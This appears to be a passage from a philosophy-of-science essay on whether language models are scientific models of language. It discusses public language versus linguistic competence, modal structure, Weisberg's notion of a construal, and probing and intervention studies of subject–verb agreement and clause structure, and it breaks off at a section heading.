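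The two findings are compatible, because a single book takes up very little of a model's capacity. If the Harry Potter book has 100,000 tokens and each takes 3 bits to store, the total is 300,000 bits, or about a millionth of what a model with 70 billion parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. The corpus view is therefore right about some famous passages but wrong about the network as a whole. A blurry copy needs less room than an exact one, as a defender of Chiang could point out. But a network with a low validation loss can predict texts outside its training data, whereas a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help predict another.

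Van Rooij's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a good summary of data may explain nothing. But such a summary can still be about the things the data describe. Kepler's laws, which summarised Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions, were about the planets even though they didn't explain why the planets moved as they did.

### A public language

Grindrod proposes that language models are models of public languages. He argues from claims about linguistic conventions that he thinks anyone who believes in such conventions would accept. Conventions belong to groups, not individuals. They must also show in actual use, since there would be no convention of putting English adjectives before nouns if nobody did so. Conventions cover grammar and meaning as well as sound. The best evidence about them is therefore a large record of many people using the language, which is what developers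 train networks on. A network that predicts such a record well will have learned conventions along with other regularities.

Grindrod's argument needs only the claim that conventions leave traces in usage, so it doesn't depend on a particular theory of what conventions are. The usual starting point is David Lewis's 1969 work, which holds that conventions are regularities people adopt to solve coordination problems, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. Critics have since disputed almost every part of his theory, including the idea that conventions are regularities.

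Noam Chomsky objects that public languages, which he called "mere artifacts" in 1986, are unfit for scientific study. He thinks linguists must describe the internal systems of individual speakers to explain why a sentence is well formed, and that the public language adds nothing to that explanation. He also considers the borders between public languages arbitrary. Speakers of some dialects that we call German cannot understand certain other German dialects, although their own dialects are very close to ones that we call Dutch.

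Grindrod adopts the pluralism of the philosophers Carlos Santana and Robert Stainton. They hold that linguists can study language as a mental, social or abstract object, and that none of these is the only proper subject of linguistics. A linguist needs the mental object to explain how a speaker's mind assembles a sentence, and the social object to explain why English speakers stopped saying "thou". Santana argues that Chomsky can rule out the social object only by defining "linguistic fact" so narrowly that it excludes facts about communication and language change.

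Stainton adds that many things are partly physical, partly mental and partly cultural, such as lasagna and the Canadian dollar. Vague borders also do not prevent serious research. Economists study wages in the North of England, even though someone has to decide where the North begins. The philosopher Ruth Millikan describes public language as a mass of overlapping conventions that cluster in particular communities, and linguists can study those conventions without having to decide which of them make up German.

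These replies seem enough to make a public language a legitimate target. But they don't show that a network separates the conventions of English from everything else that helps to predict English text, and Grindrod accepts that networks also absorb many facts. Training penalises a network for assigning high probability to "snow is black", which is grammatical but false, and also to "snow are white", which is true but ungrammatical. The difference between the two kinds of mistake depends on what speakers would correct and why, which the loss doesn't measure. Grindrod's solution is to match features inside the network to particular conventions, which requires a detailed construal.

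### Linguistic competence

Chomsky's preferred target is competence, the internal system that lets an individual speaker produce and understand sentences. Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, argues that linguists are unlikely to learn much about competence from neural networks. Engineers train networks on performance, which is what people say and write, so a network could reveal competence only if performance reflects competence fairly closely.

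Researchers have often treated performance as competence plus noise. People hesitate and lose track of long sentences, but perhaps such accidents average out. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), for instance, suggests that one might build a model of performance by adding noise or limited resources to a model of competence. If speech worked like this, a network with enough data might recover the competence behind it. In the same way, if a thermometer's readings scatter randomly by a degree on either side of the true temperature, the average of a thousand readings will be very accurate. But if the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the average will also be two degrees too high, however many readings are taken.

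Dupre thinks that performance departs from competence systematically, partly because other mental systems contribute material. "Hello" and "ouch", for example, don't combine grammatically with other words and may not come from the grammar. He suggests that speakers also learn some whole constructions separately, such as echo questions ("Alejandro said what?"), in which the question word stays at the end instead of moving to the front, and sentences that drop the subject ("Saw Marcel at the shops earlier. Seems well."). A grammar could allow for both, but it would be more complicated, and linguists would find it harder to explain how children acquire it and how it evolved. Dupre therefore prefers to count them as learned exceptions. Nothing in a training text marks them as exceptions, so a network is likely to treat them like any other English.

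Speech and writing can also hide structure. According to mainstream generative grammar, the tradition that Chomsky founded, "The team that the millionaire bought lost" has an unpronounced second copy of "the team" after "bought". Linguists posit the copy because listeners understand the phrase in both places, as what the millionaire bought and as what lost. A corpus contains only the copy that people pronounce. Linguists can also use evidence from other languages, the brain and children's mistakes, but networks aren't trained on any of this.

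Dupre argues that different rules from a person's, perhaps simpler ones, could produce the same text, and that engineers who want good text have no reason to prefer the human rules. Similarly, when someone answers "56" to seven times eight, the answer doesn't show whether they remembered it or worked it out. Dupre doesn't claim that a network could never acquire the same rules as a person.

If Dupre is right, looking inside a network is a poor way to find out how people process sentences. For example, linguists disagree about whether "Mikhail wants to read regularly" and "Mikhail seems to read regularly" involve the same grammatical operation. Finding that a network processes the two sentences alike, or differently, would be poor evidence about whether people do.

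Millière replies that the argument is conditional, as Dupre himself says, on the generative view that competence and performance are far apart. Other schools, such as construction grammar, keep their theories closer to observable speech. Their supporters also distinguish what speakers know from slips of the tongue, but they think speech reveals the rules more directly. Conversely, Millière adds, if networks acquire a rich grammar from text alone, that is some reason to doubt that the gap is so wide. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) similarly suggests that, if linguists who reject a sharp distinction between competence and performance are right, we might learn something about the core of human grammar from how networks behave.

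Classing awkward constructions as exceptions also has a drawback. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has complained that the distinction between competence and performance can protect a grammatical theory from being refuted by any observation. A network that treats echo questions as ordinary English is wrong only if the theory that excludes them is true. Ladyman and Nefdt also point out that if performance revealed nothing about competence, most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to linguistics.

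Competence is harder to defend as a target than a public language, because a model's success in predicting what people write is direct evidence about usage but only indirect evidence about a speaker's mind.

### Modal structure

Ladyman and Nefdt think a language model can capture something about language itself without reproducing how the mind works. They start from eight theses about scientific models that they regard as widely accepted, and defend a ninth. The Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit illustrates them all.

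| Thesis | Newtonian model of Mercury |
|---|---|
| Representing a real system usually takes a model as well as a theory | Newton's laws apply to Mercury only with the addition of masses, positions and momenta |
| Models are approximate and idealised | The planet and the Sun are points |
| A model may omit causes or mechanisms | It has a force of gravity but no account of how gravity travels |
| A model need not match its target exactly | The calculated orbit is slightly wrong |
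| One system can have several models | Astronomers have also used Earth-centred models |
| Models are incomplete | It omits Mercury's magnetic field |
| Different purposes need different models | It is no use for studying how Mercury interacts with the solar wind |
| Models can have surplus structure | Its Sun is at rest in space, which nobody has to take literally |
| Models can capture modal structure | It also gives the orbits that Mercury would follow from other starting positions |

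Most of these theses answer objections. A language model may be biased, incomplete and full of surplus structure, but good models in physics can be too. The ninth thesis makes the positive claim, which is about modal structure. A model captures this structure when it correctly represents what could or must happen, as well as what has happened. Kepler's model puts Mercury and Venus inside the Earth's orbit, so both must show a full set of phases, like the Moon. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model also predicted planetary positions well, but it kept Venus on our side of the Sun, where it could never look nearly full. Observing the phases therefore distinguished the two models much more clearly than observing positions in the sky.

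Ladyman and Nefdt take lasting predictive success as a sign that a model has captured some modal structure. They look for such structure in language models by considering three features that most linguists attribute to human language: hierarchical grammar, compositional meaning and implicature.

**Hierarchy.** In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. English speakers find the right noun from the sentence's structure, in which "to the cabinet" is part of a larger phrase about keys. Linguists call an intervening noun such as "cabinet" an attractor if its number differs from the subject's. Ladyman and Nefdt cite an early experiment in which a network chose the right verb form 99 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent of the time when there were four attractors.

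These figures come from a network that Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained on sentences labelled with the number of the verb, not from a language model. When they trained a similar network only to predict the next word, it made eight times as many errors, and it did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. A much larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters, still chose wrongly in 28.5 per cent of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting words was not enough to teach a network this kind of grammar.

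Later networks, including the LSTMs that Baroni and his colleagues tested in four languages, proved this conclusion wrong. By October 2025, *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* described it as almost taken for granted that language models produce grammatical text. Researchers now test agreement on a far larger scale. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) contains more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in agreement, so the topic or the rarity of the other words cannot explain why a model gives the correct one a higher probability.

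Attractors still have an effect. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) tested transformers on sentences about slogans on posters. All of them gave the wrong verb form a lower probability than the right one. But after a singular subject, a plural intervening noun, as in "The slogan on the posters were", lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits, making the error about five times more probable. The effect was much weaker when the subject was plural and the attractor singular. Linzen and colleagues mention that people show a similar asymmetry.

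*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* suggests that models that make such errors may be relying on specific patterns or rules of thumb instead of a general rule of agreement. But people who know the rule also make these errors, so the errors don't settle the matter. A better test is whether a model can handle words it has never seen. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces the subjects of its test sentences with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs", and puts up to three attractors before the verb. A model cannot pass by remembering which verbs usually follow "wugs". The paper concludes that language models, including some that also process images, generalise beyond the co-occurrence of words.

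**Compositionality.** The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Anyone who understands "Susan taught Steven" therefore also understands "Steven taught Susan". In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, an artificial set of commands paired with actions, in which "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Researchers train a network on some combinations and test it on others. If it has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", it should carry out "jump twice" correctly. Because the commands are artificial, researchers can control exactly which combinations appear in training. Early networks had mixed results, and according to Ladyman and Nefdt, transformers have since improved significantly on such tests.

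Computer code provides another test. Veres describes how OpenAI's researchers gave Codex, a 2021 model trained on programs, chains of simple instructions such as "convert the string to lowercase" and "remove all vowels". Its success rate fell exponentially as the chains grew longer. If a model carries out each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes five steps in 59 per cent of cases and ten in only 35 per cent. So an exponential fall can come from unreliable steps as well as from an inability to combine them. Newer models have long since surpassed Codex, but how to interpret success remains unsettled, because linguists and engineers don't agree on a definition of compositionality, and a published test such as SCAN may have been in a model's training data.

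**Implicature.** People often convey something that their words do not literally mean. If a professor's reference for a philosophy student mentions only punctuality and neat handwriting, readers infer that the student is not much good at philosophy. The philosopher Paul Grice called this implicature. He argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be cooperative, so they look for a reason when a remark seems unhelpful. Chatbots routinely handle simple cases. For example, when someone asks whether a chatbot could summarise an article, it usually provides a summary instead of answering "yes".

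Ladyman and Nefdt discuss less direct studies, which test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. Many researchers think implicature requires this ability. In a typical test, someone hides an object, another person moves it, and the model has to predict where the first person will look. Max van Duijn and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT models did better on such tests than both base models and children aged seven to ten. They suggested that fine-tuning might have helped by rewarding cooperation. If so, the models' success partly reflects what developers wanted from an assistant, which makes it weaker evidence about what a network can learn from ordinary English text. The models' training data may also have included online copies of the tests.

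Agreement is the best supported of the three features, because researchers can change one word and know which answer is right.

### Between Ptolemy and Kepler

Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that, as models of language, language models lie somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system. Kepler described how the planets move but not the force responsible, which Newton later explained. Similarly, Ladyman and Nefdt think language models describe the "kinematics" of language use, the patterns in what people say, but not its mental causes. Placing language models short of Kepler's model leaves open the possibility that some of their successful predictions, like Ptolemy's, come from mechanisms that resemble nothing in the system being modelled.

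The comparison is helpful, but it takes very little to capture some modal structure. Ladyman and Nefdt write that the corpus must have modal structure because it is predictable, and that this is what they mean by the term. They also allow that a mere record of planetary positions captures some modal structure if the record contains regularities that continue to hold. On this definition, any successful predictor captures some, including a table of word counts. They accept that modal structure comes in degrees, so they need a way to tell how much a given model has captured, and of what kind.

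Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has learned English agreement. Linzen and colleagues trained one network on whole sentences and another on only the common nouns in each sentence, in order, without the function words that reveal its structure. The nouns-only network chose the wrong verb form 4.2 per cent of the time, because most English sentences are simple. The whole-sentence network was wrong 0.8 per cent of the time, so both look successful. But when the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, the nouns-only network was wrong in 46 per cent of cases and the whole-sentence network in about 6 per cent. The nouns-only network had learned a pattern that usually matches English agreement, and had largely missed what English requires when the two differ.

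A claim about modal structure is therefore informative when it specifies which possibilities a model gets right and someone has tested the model on cases where a rival pattern would give a different result. The phases of Venus were such a case for Kepler's and Ptolemy's models. Sentences with attractors and invented nouns serve the same purpose for language models.

A language model may give a sentence a low probability because it is ungrammatical, because it is false, or because nobody would bother to write it. Grammarians care about the first reason, and pairs of sentences that differ only in agreement help isolate it. A high score on such pairs is evidence that the model has captured this part of English grammar, but not that it has captured what English speakers can mean or imply.

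### Idealisation or error?

Whether a feature of the network is inaccurate depends on what the network is meant to model. Llama's ability to recite Harry Potter makes it a more accurate model of its training text but a less accurate model of English, because English allows many ways to continue the book's opening words and Llama strongly favours one. A linguist who knows this can accept the inaccuracy as a harmless idealisation and keep famous books out of the test sentences. If the linguist doesn't know, it is an error that could make some constructions look far more predictable than they are.

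A network that treats echo questions such as "Alejandro said what?" as ordinary English is accurate about both the corpus and the public language, since people do write and accept such questions. But on Dupre's view of competence, it misclassifies a learned exception as a product of the grammar. A generative linguist might tolerate this error when using the network to study something unrelated, such as agreement, but not when using it to find out which constructions the grammar produces.

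In a model of standard English, the raised probability of "were" after "The slogan on the posters" is a fault, because standard English requires "was". A grammarian might accept it as an idealisation if the correct form were still more probable in every sentence that mattered. For a psychologist who studies reading errors, it may be the most accurate feature of the model, because readers make the same kind of mistake.

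## How can the parts of a language model be matched to parts of language?

A construal, in Weisberg's sense, specifies what the parts of a model stand for and how accurate they have to be. Nobody wrote one for a language model's weights, so linguists who want to learn about English by studying a network's internals have to work one out after training and then test it.

### Weisberg's construal

Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, divides a construal into four parts, and his main example is Volterra's work on fish. After the First World War, the biologist Umberto D'Ancona studied Italian fish market records. He found that sharks and other predators had become more common in the Adriatic during the war, when people fished less, while squid and some kinds of cod had become rarer. Volterra, who was D'Ancona's father-in-law, used the predator–prey equations to explain why.

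The assignment specifies the target and which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target. In Volterra's model, x stands for the prey fish in the Adriatic and y for their predators. The scope is the set of aspects of the target that the model is supposed to cover. Volterra's equations have no terms for the weather, crowding or where the fish live. If he had included these in the scope, the equations would have implied that none of them makes any difference, and they would have been a poor model.

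The other two parts are standards of accuracy. Dynamical fidelity criteria set how close the model's output must come to the real figures. In Weisberg's example, the tolerance is 10 animals, so if the model predicts 50 sharks, a count of 57 is acceptable but 63 is not. Representational fidelity criteria concern whether the model gets the right results for the right reasons, which usually requires its internal structure to match the causes at work in the target. The statistician Egon Pearson objected that D'Ancona had overlooked changes in fishing techniques. If those changes had produced the pattern in the market records, the equations would have matched the records for the wrong reason.

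A modest construal for a language model is easy to write. The assignment matches the probability of each next word with how often people write that word in that context, and the scope is written English. The dynamical criterion might be that each probability must lie within a factor of two of the real frequency. If people continue a phrase with "tea" 10 per cent of the time, the model must give "tea" a probability between 5 and 20 per cent. There is no representational criterion, because on this construal nothing inside the network stands for anything. Grindrod quotes Nefdt's remark that neural networks have remarkable dynamical fidelity but lack representational fidelity. Grindrod's own proposal, to match features inside the network with linguistic conventions, requires all four parts, including a representational criterion.

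### A construal after the fact

Modellers usually adjust a model to fit its construal. If Volterra had wanted to include crowding, he could have added a term for it. But an engineer who wants a language model to match English relative clauses more closely does not know which weights to change. Grindrod considers the objection that a language model cannot have a construal because nobody can adjust the model to fit one.

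The objection would also rule out the fruit fly as a model. Weisberg points out that scientists can discover models as well as build them, and that nobody assembled the fruit fly from its molecules. Biologists worked out what its genes do long after they had begun to breed it. They have reason to apply some of the results to people because flies and people share ancestors. The corresponding reason to apply results from a language model to a language is that the model learned from text written by speakers of that language. This reason is weaker because the text also reflects what the speakers knew and wanted, so the match between model and language needs more testing.

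Grindrod accepts that working out the construal becomes a large research project. He adds that developers have some indirect control, because they test each model on tasks such as judging whether sentences are grammatical, and keep the designs that do well. Weisberg's *Validating Idealized Models* is useful for this project because it treats claims about how a model relates to its target as hypotheses, which evidence can confirm even when the model contains many known falsehoods.

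One of his examples is BEFORE, a computer model of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. Its rules describe how trees in a small patch grow, shade each other and fall in storms. When ecologists ran the model, it produced a mosaic of patches at different stages of growth, as in natural forests. They took this as evidence for the model because they had not written the mosaic into the rules. Grammatical structure inside a language model would likewise be informative because no engineer put it there.

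### Opacity and link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting what the model has picked up to what happens in the target. She disagrees with the many people who think the main obstacle is opacity, which means that a network has too many weights for anyone to follow how it reaches its output.

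Her first example is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board soon became segregated, even though coins stayed in place when as few as 30 per cent of their neighbours were of their own kind. Running the model with coins or on a computer, in any programming language, makes no difference. But the model could explain segregation in real cities only once there was evidence that people move for such reasons. For years there was none, and later studies provided a limited amount.

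Sullivan then compares neural networks that are equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as healthy or as melanoma, a skin cancer, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, and they decide which moles to biopsy largely by looking at them. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs attention, even though nobody can trace its calculations. Its training photographs showed mainly white skin, so this understanding doesn't extend to patients with darker skin.

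Another network learned to tell gay people from straight people in photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it picked out the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But, as they admitted, the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why this network is so much less enlightening than the first, since the two are equally opaque.

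This is persuasive up to a point, but opacity can cause link uncertainty. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside a mole they suspect is cancerous before photographing it. A network could then do well by detecting rulers, and what doctors know about the appearance of moles would be irrelevant to how it works. To rule this out, researchers have to test the network on pictures without rulers or find out what it responds to. Grindrod likewise sees research on the inner workings of language models as a way to reduce link uncertainty.

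Sullivan's argument also implies that a language model may be a better guide to some parts of language than to others. There is overwhelming evidence that English verbs agree with their subjects, so a network that tracks subjects can be matched to a well-established feature of English. If it tracks something that only one school of linguists believes in, the link between the network and language is much less certain.

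### A sceptical assessment

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) are much more negative, concluding in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* that language models "hardly offer any explanations for language". They judge language models by four components of any scientific model, which they take from van Rooij: the object, or target; the medium that represents it; the meaning, or what we learn about the target from the model; and the user.

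About the object, they argue that ChatGPT makes errors that no speaker would make. It detected agreement mistakes only some of the time, and once defended a sentence by claiming that "was" agreed with the plural subject "sounds". Their complaint about the medium is secrecy. ChatGPT gave 2021 as its knowledge cutoff but correctly named Elon Musk as head of Twitter, which he became in 2022, so outsiders could not tell what it had been trained on. As for meaning, ChatGPT failed to distinguish a sentence that is ungrammatical in standard English but acceptable in Belfast from one that they think no human language would allow.

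These examples are weak evidence about language models in general because they come from a few conversations with a chatbot in early 2023, and current systems are far better. Leivada and colleagues also asked the chatbot to comment on grammar, which many fluent speakers do badly. Linguists can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, and they can avoid the secrecy by using open models such as Pythia.

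Leivada and colleagues make a stronger point about the user. They say that a linguist should start with a question about language and treat an effect found in a network as something to explain, not as an explanation. They say they would change their minds if a language model predicted that one type of sentence is harder to parse than another, linguists had no independent reason to expect this, and experiments showed that it is true of people. They knew of no such case. Finding a familiar grammatical category inside a network doesn't meet this standard, although it could be a step towards meeting it.

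### The structural probe

Researchers usually look for a grammatical category by training a probe, a small classifier or mapping that reads a given property from a network's internal activity. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the best-known probe for grammar, which is used to find syntax trees. In these trees, each word is linked to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb, so "dogs" and "cats" are each linked to "chase". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so each noun is 1 link from the verb and 2 links from the other noun.

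At each layer, the network has a vector h for every word. The structural probe is a table of numbers B that transforms these vectors, and training adjusts B until, for words i and j,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the left-hand side is the sum of the squares of its entries. Suppose that the vectors have only three entries each:

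dogs = (3, 1, 5), chase = (1, 1, 2), cats = (1, 3, 7)

Without the probe, the squared distances are 13 between "dogs" and "chase", 29 between "chase" and "cats", and 12 between "dogs" and "cats". The two nouns are closest, perhaps because both name animals. If B halves the first two entries and discards the third, the squared distances equal the distances in the tree. The difference between "dogs" and "chase" is (2, 0, 3), which B turns into (1, 0), with a squared length of 1. For "cats" and "chase" the result is (0, 1), which also has a squared length of 1, and for "dogs" and "cats" it is (1, −1), which has a squared length of 2.

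A program recovers the tree from the distances by connecting all the words so that the total length of the links is as short as possible. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that a complete set of distances fits only one tree. Finding a B for one sentence would be trivial, so researchers train a single B on thousands of sentences that linguists have annotated, and test it on others. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls what B keeps of the original vectors a "syntactic subspace". This subspace is a set of directions in the space of vectors, not a particular weight or unit, and it is a candidate for the kind of part that an assignment needs.

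Manning and colleagues brought together the evidence about BERT in 2020. The structural probe recovered roughly four-fifths of the links in new sentences. They also tested how well single attention heads predict which word each word depends on, counting the word given most weight as the head's prediction. The best head was right for 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word, so no single head contains anything like a whole grammar. But the heads that specialise in one relation were over 75 per cent accurate on direct objects, on the nouns that go with "the" or "a", and on the objects of prepositions. Grindrod expects most relations to involve patterns spread over many parts of the network.

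The structural probe does not show which noun is the subject, because the distances between words are the same in "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs". *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore proposes reading the type and direction of a relation from both the angle and the distance between words.

### From presence to use

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. For example, the probe may have learned the task by itself. If a network's vectors have 4,096 entries and B has 64 rows, B contains 262,144 adjustable numbers. In 2019, Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 7 and "run" always a 3, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The labels have nothing to do with grammar,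 so a probe that predicts them well is good at memorising. Suppose, with invented figures, that a complex probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 92 per cent, while a simple probe scores 96 and 70. The simple probe is better evidence about the network, because its accuracy is 26 points lower on the control task, compared with 5 points for the complex probe.

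A probe may also pick up clues other than the one the researcher is studying. Anyone who knows what the words in "Dogs chase cats" mean can guess how they fit together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested two probes on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Both did worse than on ordinary sentences, so part of their success on those sentences had come from meaning, but they usually still did better than simple baselines.

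Even a probe without these faults shows only that the information is present. A botanist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use that record. Millière and Buckner therefore require evidence that the network uses the information, which researchers get by changing the information and observing the effect. In 2022, Karim Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number (singular or plural) from BERT's vectors, and BERT became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

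Millière and Buckner suggest a further test using the network's mistakes. Suppose the network predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" from the vectors at that moment, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then a wrong value for grammatical number probably caused the mistake. If the probe reads "singular" all along, the fault is somewhere else.

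Causal abstraction, a method developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, extends such experiments into a systematic procedure. Researchers first write down a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb form to match". They then propose which part of the network stands for the subject's number, and swap the contents of that part between two sentences. For example, "The key to the cabinets" needs "is", while "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are". If the part holds the subject's number, moving its contents from the second sentence to the first should change the network's prediction from "is" to "are". If it holds the number of the nearest noun, the prediction should remain "is", because "cabinet" is singular. The researchers repeat this with many pairs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. If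 it matches in 930 of 1,000 pairs, the algorithm is a good but imperfect description of this part of the network's behaviour.

This is much closer to what Weisberg means by getting the right results for the right reasons. It shares a weakness with probes, however, because a sufficiently complicated mapping between algorithm and network can make almost any algorithm fit. Researchers therefore usually allow only simple mappings. An intervention can also put a network into a state that never occurs when it reads ordinary text, and its behaviour may then be poor evidence of how it normally works.

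### Recent results

According to Millière and Buckner, researchers have traced several grammatical abilities to circuits, subsets of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues found circuits for subject–verb agreement in 2024, and Sasha Boguraev and colleagues found them in 2025 for the relation between fillers and gaps, as in "what the lion devoured".

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for structure that the structural probe's training could not have supplied. Universal Dependencies is the annotation scheme from which most such probes learn. Chen and Chin compared questions of three kinds:

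- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In the annotation, the lower subject ("him" or "he") is always one link from its verb, so a probe that reproduced only the annotation would give the same distance in all three questions. Chen and Chin trained probes on 13 models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,000 sets of such questions. In every model, and at most layers, the distance between subject and verb was shortest in the "think" questions, longer in the "see" questions and longest in the "expect" questions.

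The number of intervening words cannot explain this, because the distances differ even between the two kinds of question in which the pair is adjacent. Only the second kind has a word, "to", between the pair. The difference also doesn't depend on the choice of main verb. When Chen and Chin used "expect" in both cases ("What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?"), the distance was again greater in the second question in all 13 models. The effects are modest, typically 0.1 to 0.3 compared with a baseline distance of about 2 or 3. The baseline is well above the single link in the annotation, so the probes' absolute distances were not accurate.

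Chen and Chin then ran a model on an "expect" question but replaced its vector for "expect" with one for "think", without changing the words that followed. If the model organises clauses as they suppose, this should move the lower subject and its verb closer together and move "what" and the lower subject further apart. The opposite replacement should have the opposite effects. All four changes matched the predictions in 8 of the 13 models. One of the others, Qwen-3-4B, showed a clear reversal for subject and verb, and Chen and Chin have no principled account of why some models depart from the pattern. As a control, they swapped verbs of the same kind, such as "think" and "believe", and found no consistent effect.

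Chen and Chin suggest one possible explanation from phase theory, the part of Chomsky's Minimalist Program which holds that speakers build sentences in self-contained stages called phases. The theory is about grammatical operations, not distances between vectors, so they add the assumption that words within a completed phase have more similar vectors. Agreement could also explain the finding, since "he ate" has a subject that agrees with a tensed verb and "him to eat" doesn't. Chen and Chin think the intervention rules this out because the words stayed the same. But the vector for "think" may encode that a tensed clause is likely to follow, so the intervention could have introduced some of the effects of tense. Link uncertainty is also high here because many linguists outside Chomsky's tradition don't accept phases, which leaves no agreed feature of English to match the finding to.

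The experiment shows that changing one part of a network's activity affects other parts, but Chen and Chin leave open whether it affects what the network writes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for caution about assuming that it does. The researchers trained three kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with each model's performance on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models from which the probes recovered syntax trees more accurately were not reliably better at giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. This held for all the grammatical phenomena together, for each one separately, and for especially difficult pairs.

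Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests remain the best measure of a model's syntactic knowledge. Networks may still use the structure that probes find, because a probe's score covers every link in a sentence, while the choice between two sentences may depend on only one. But the result does mean that a high probe score cannot replace a dynamical fidelity criterion, so researchers have to check the model's output separately.

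*Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models* searched BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 for attention heads that specialise in any of 43 grammatical relations, and argues that such heads are also influenced by other information, such as meaning. Matching a head with "direct object" alone would therefore be an idealisation. *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* argues that a network can handle grammar well without handling meaning equally well. In "The cat was chased by the dog", the cat is the subject but the dog did the chasing, so tracking subjects is not enough to track who did what.

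### A sample construal

The relation between a subject and its verb is probably the best place to try a complete construal, because linguists agree about it and researchers have studied it extensively. Suppose the target is written English as a public language.

| Part of the construal | Proposed entry | How far the evidence fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Certain directions in the network's vectors stand for the subject's number, and a short distance under B stands for the link between subject and verb | Partly. Probes find both, but the link's type and direction need a further probe, and the location varies between networks |
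| Scope | Agreement in number in standard written English, leaving out speech, who did what to whom, and how people process sentences | Filled by decision, since the modeller chooses the scope |
| Dynamical fidelity | The correct verb form is more probable in at least 95 per cent of test pairs, including pairs with misleading nouns and invented words | Largely filled for ordinary sentences, but each network needs its own test, and misleading nouns still raise the probability of errors |
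| Representational fidelity | Changing the subject's number inside the network changes the verb, and changing the number of a nearer noun does not | Partly. Erasing number harms agreement in BERT, and researchers have found circuits for agreement in other networks |

The figure of 95 per cent is arbitrary, as was Weisberg's tolerance of 10 animals. A linguist studying rare constructions might need a stricter one.

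The last row depends on the choice of target. For the Adriatic, the right reasons were the causes that made fish populations rise and fall. A convention of English determines what the verb's form depends on, but not the steps for getting from subject to verb. A network therefore meets the criterion if its choice of verb depends on the subject rather than the nearest noun, however it finds the subject. If the target were one speaker's linguistic competence, the network would also have to find the subject in roughly the way the speaker does, and none of the evidence in the table shows whether it does.

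The evidence in the table also comes from different networks. Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from BERT, which fills in missing words, while Chen and Chin studied models that predict the next word. To combine such results, Grindrod suggests that if several networks handle agreement equally well and by the same procedure, any feature in which they differ can be left out of the construal, just as the colours of the lines on an underground map don't represent anything about the tunnels. Until someone shows that the procedure is the same, a linguist who wants to use a particular network would have to fill in all four rows of the table for that network.

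## Can a language model explain how people learn and use language?

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which show that something could happen in a certain way, from how-actually explanations, which show how it does happen. Schelling's checkerboard model is a how-possibly explanation, because it showed that mild preferences could segregate a city but not that they had segregated any real one. A language model might similarly show that a learner could pick up English grammar from text alone, even if children learn it differently.

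### Two standards of explanation

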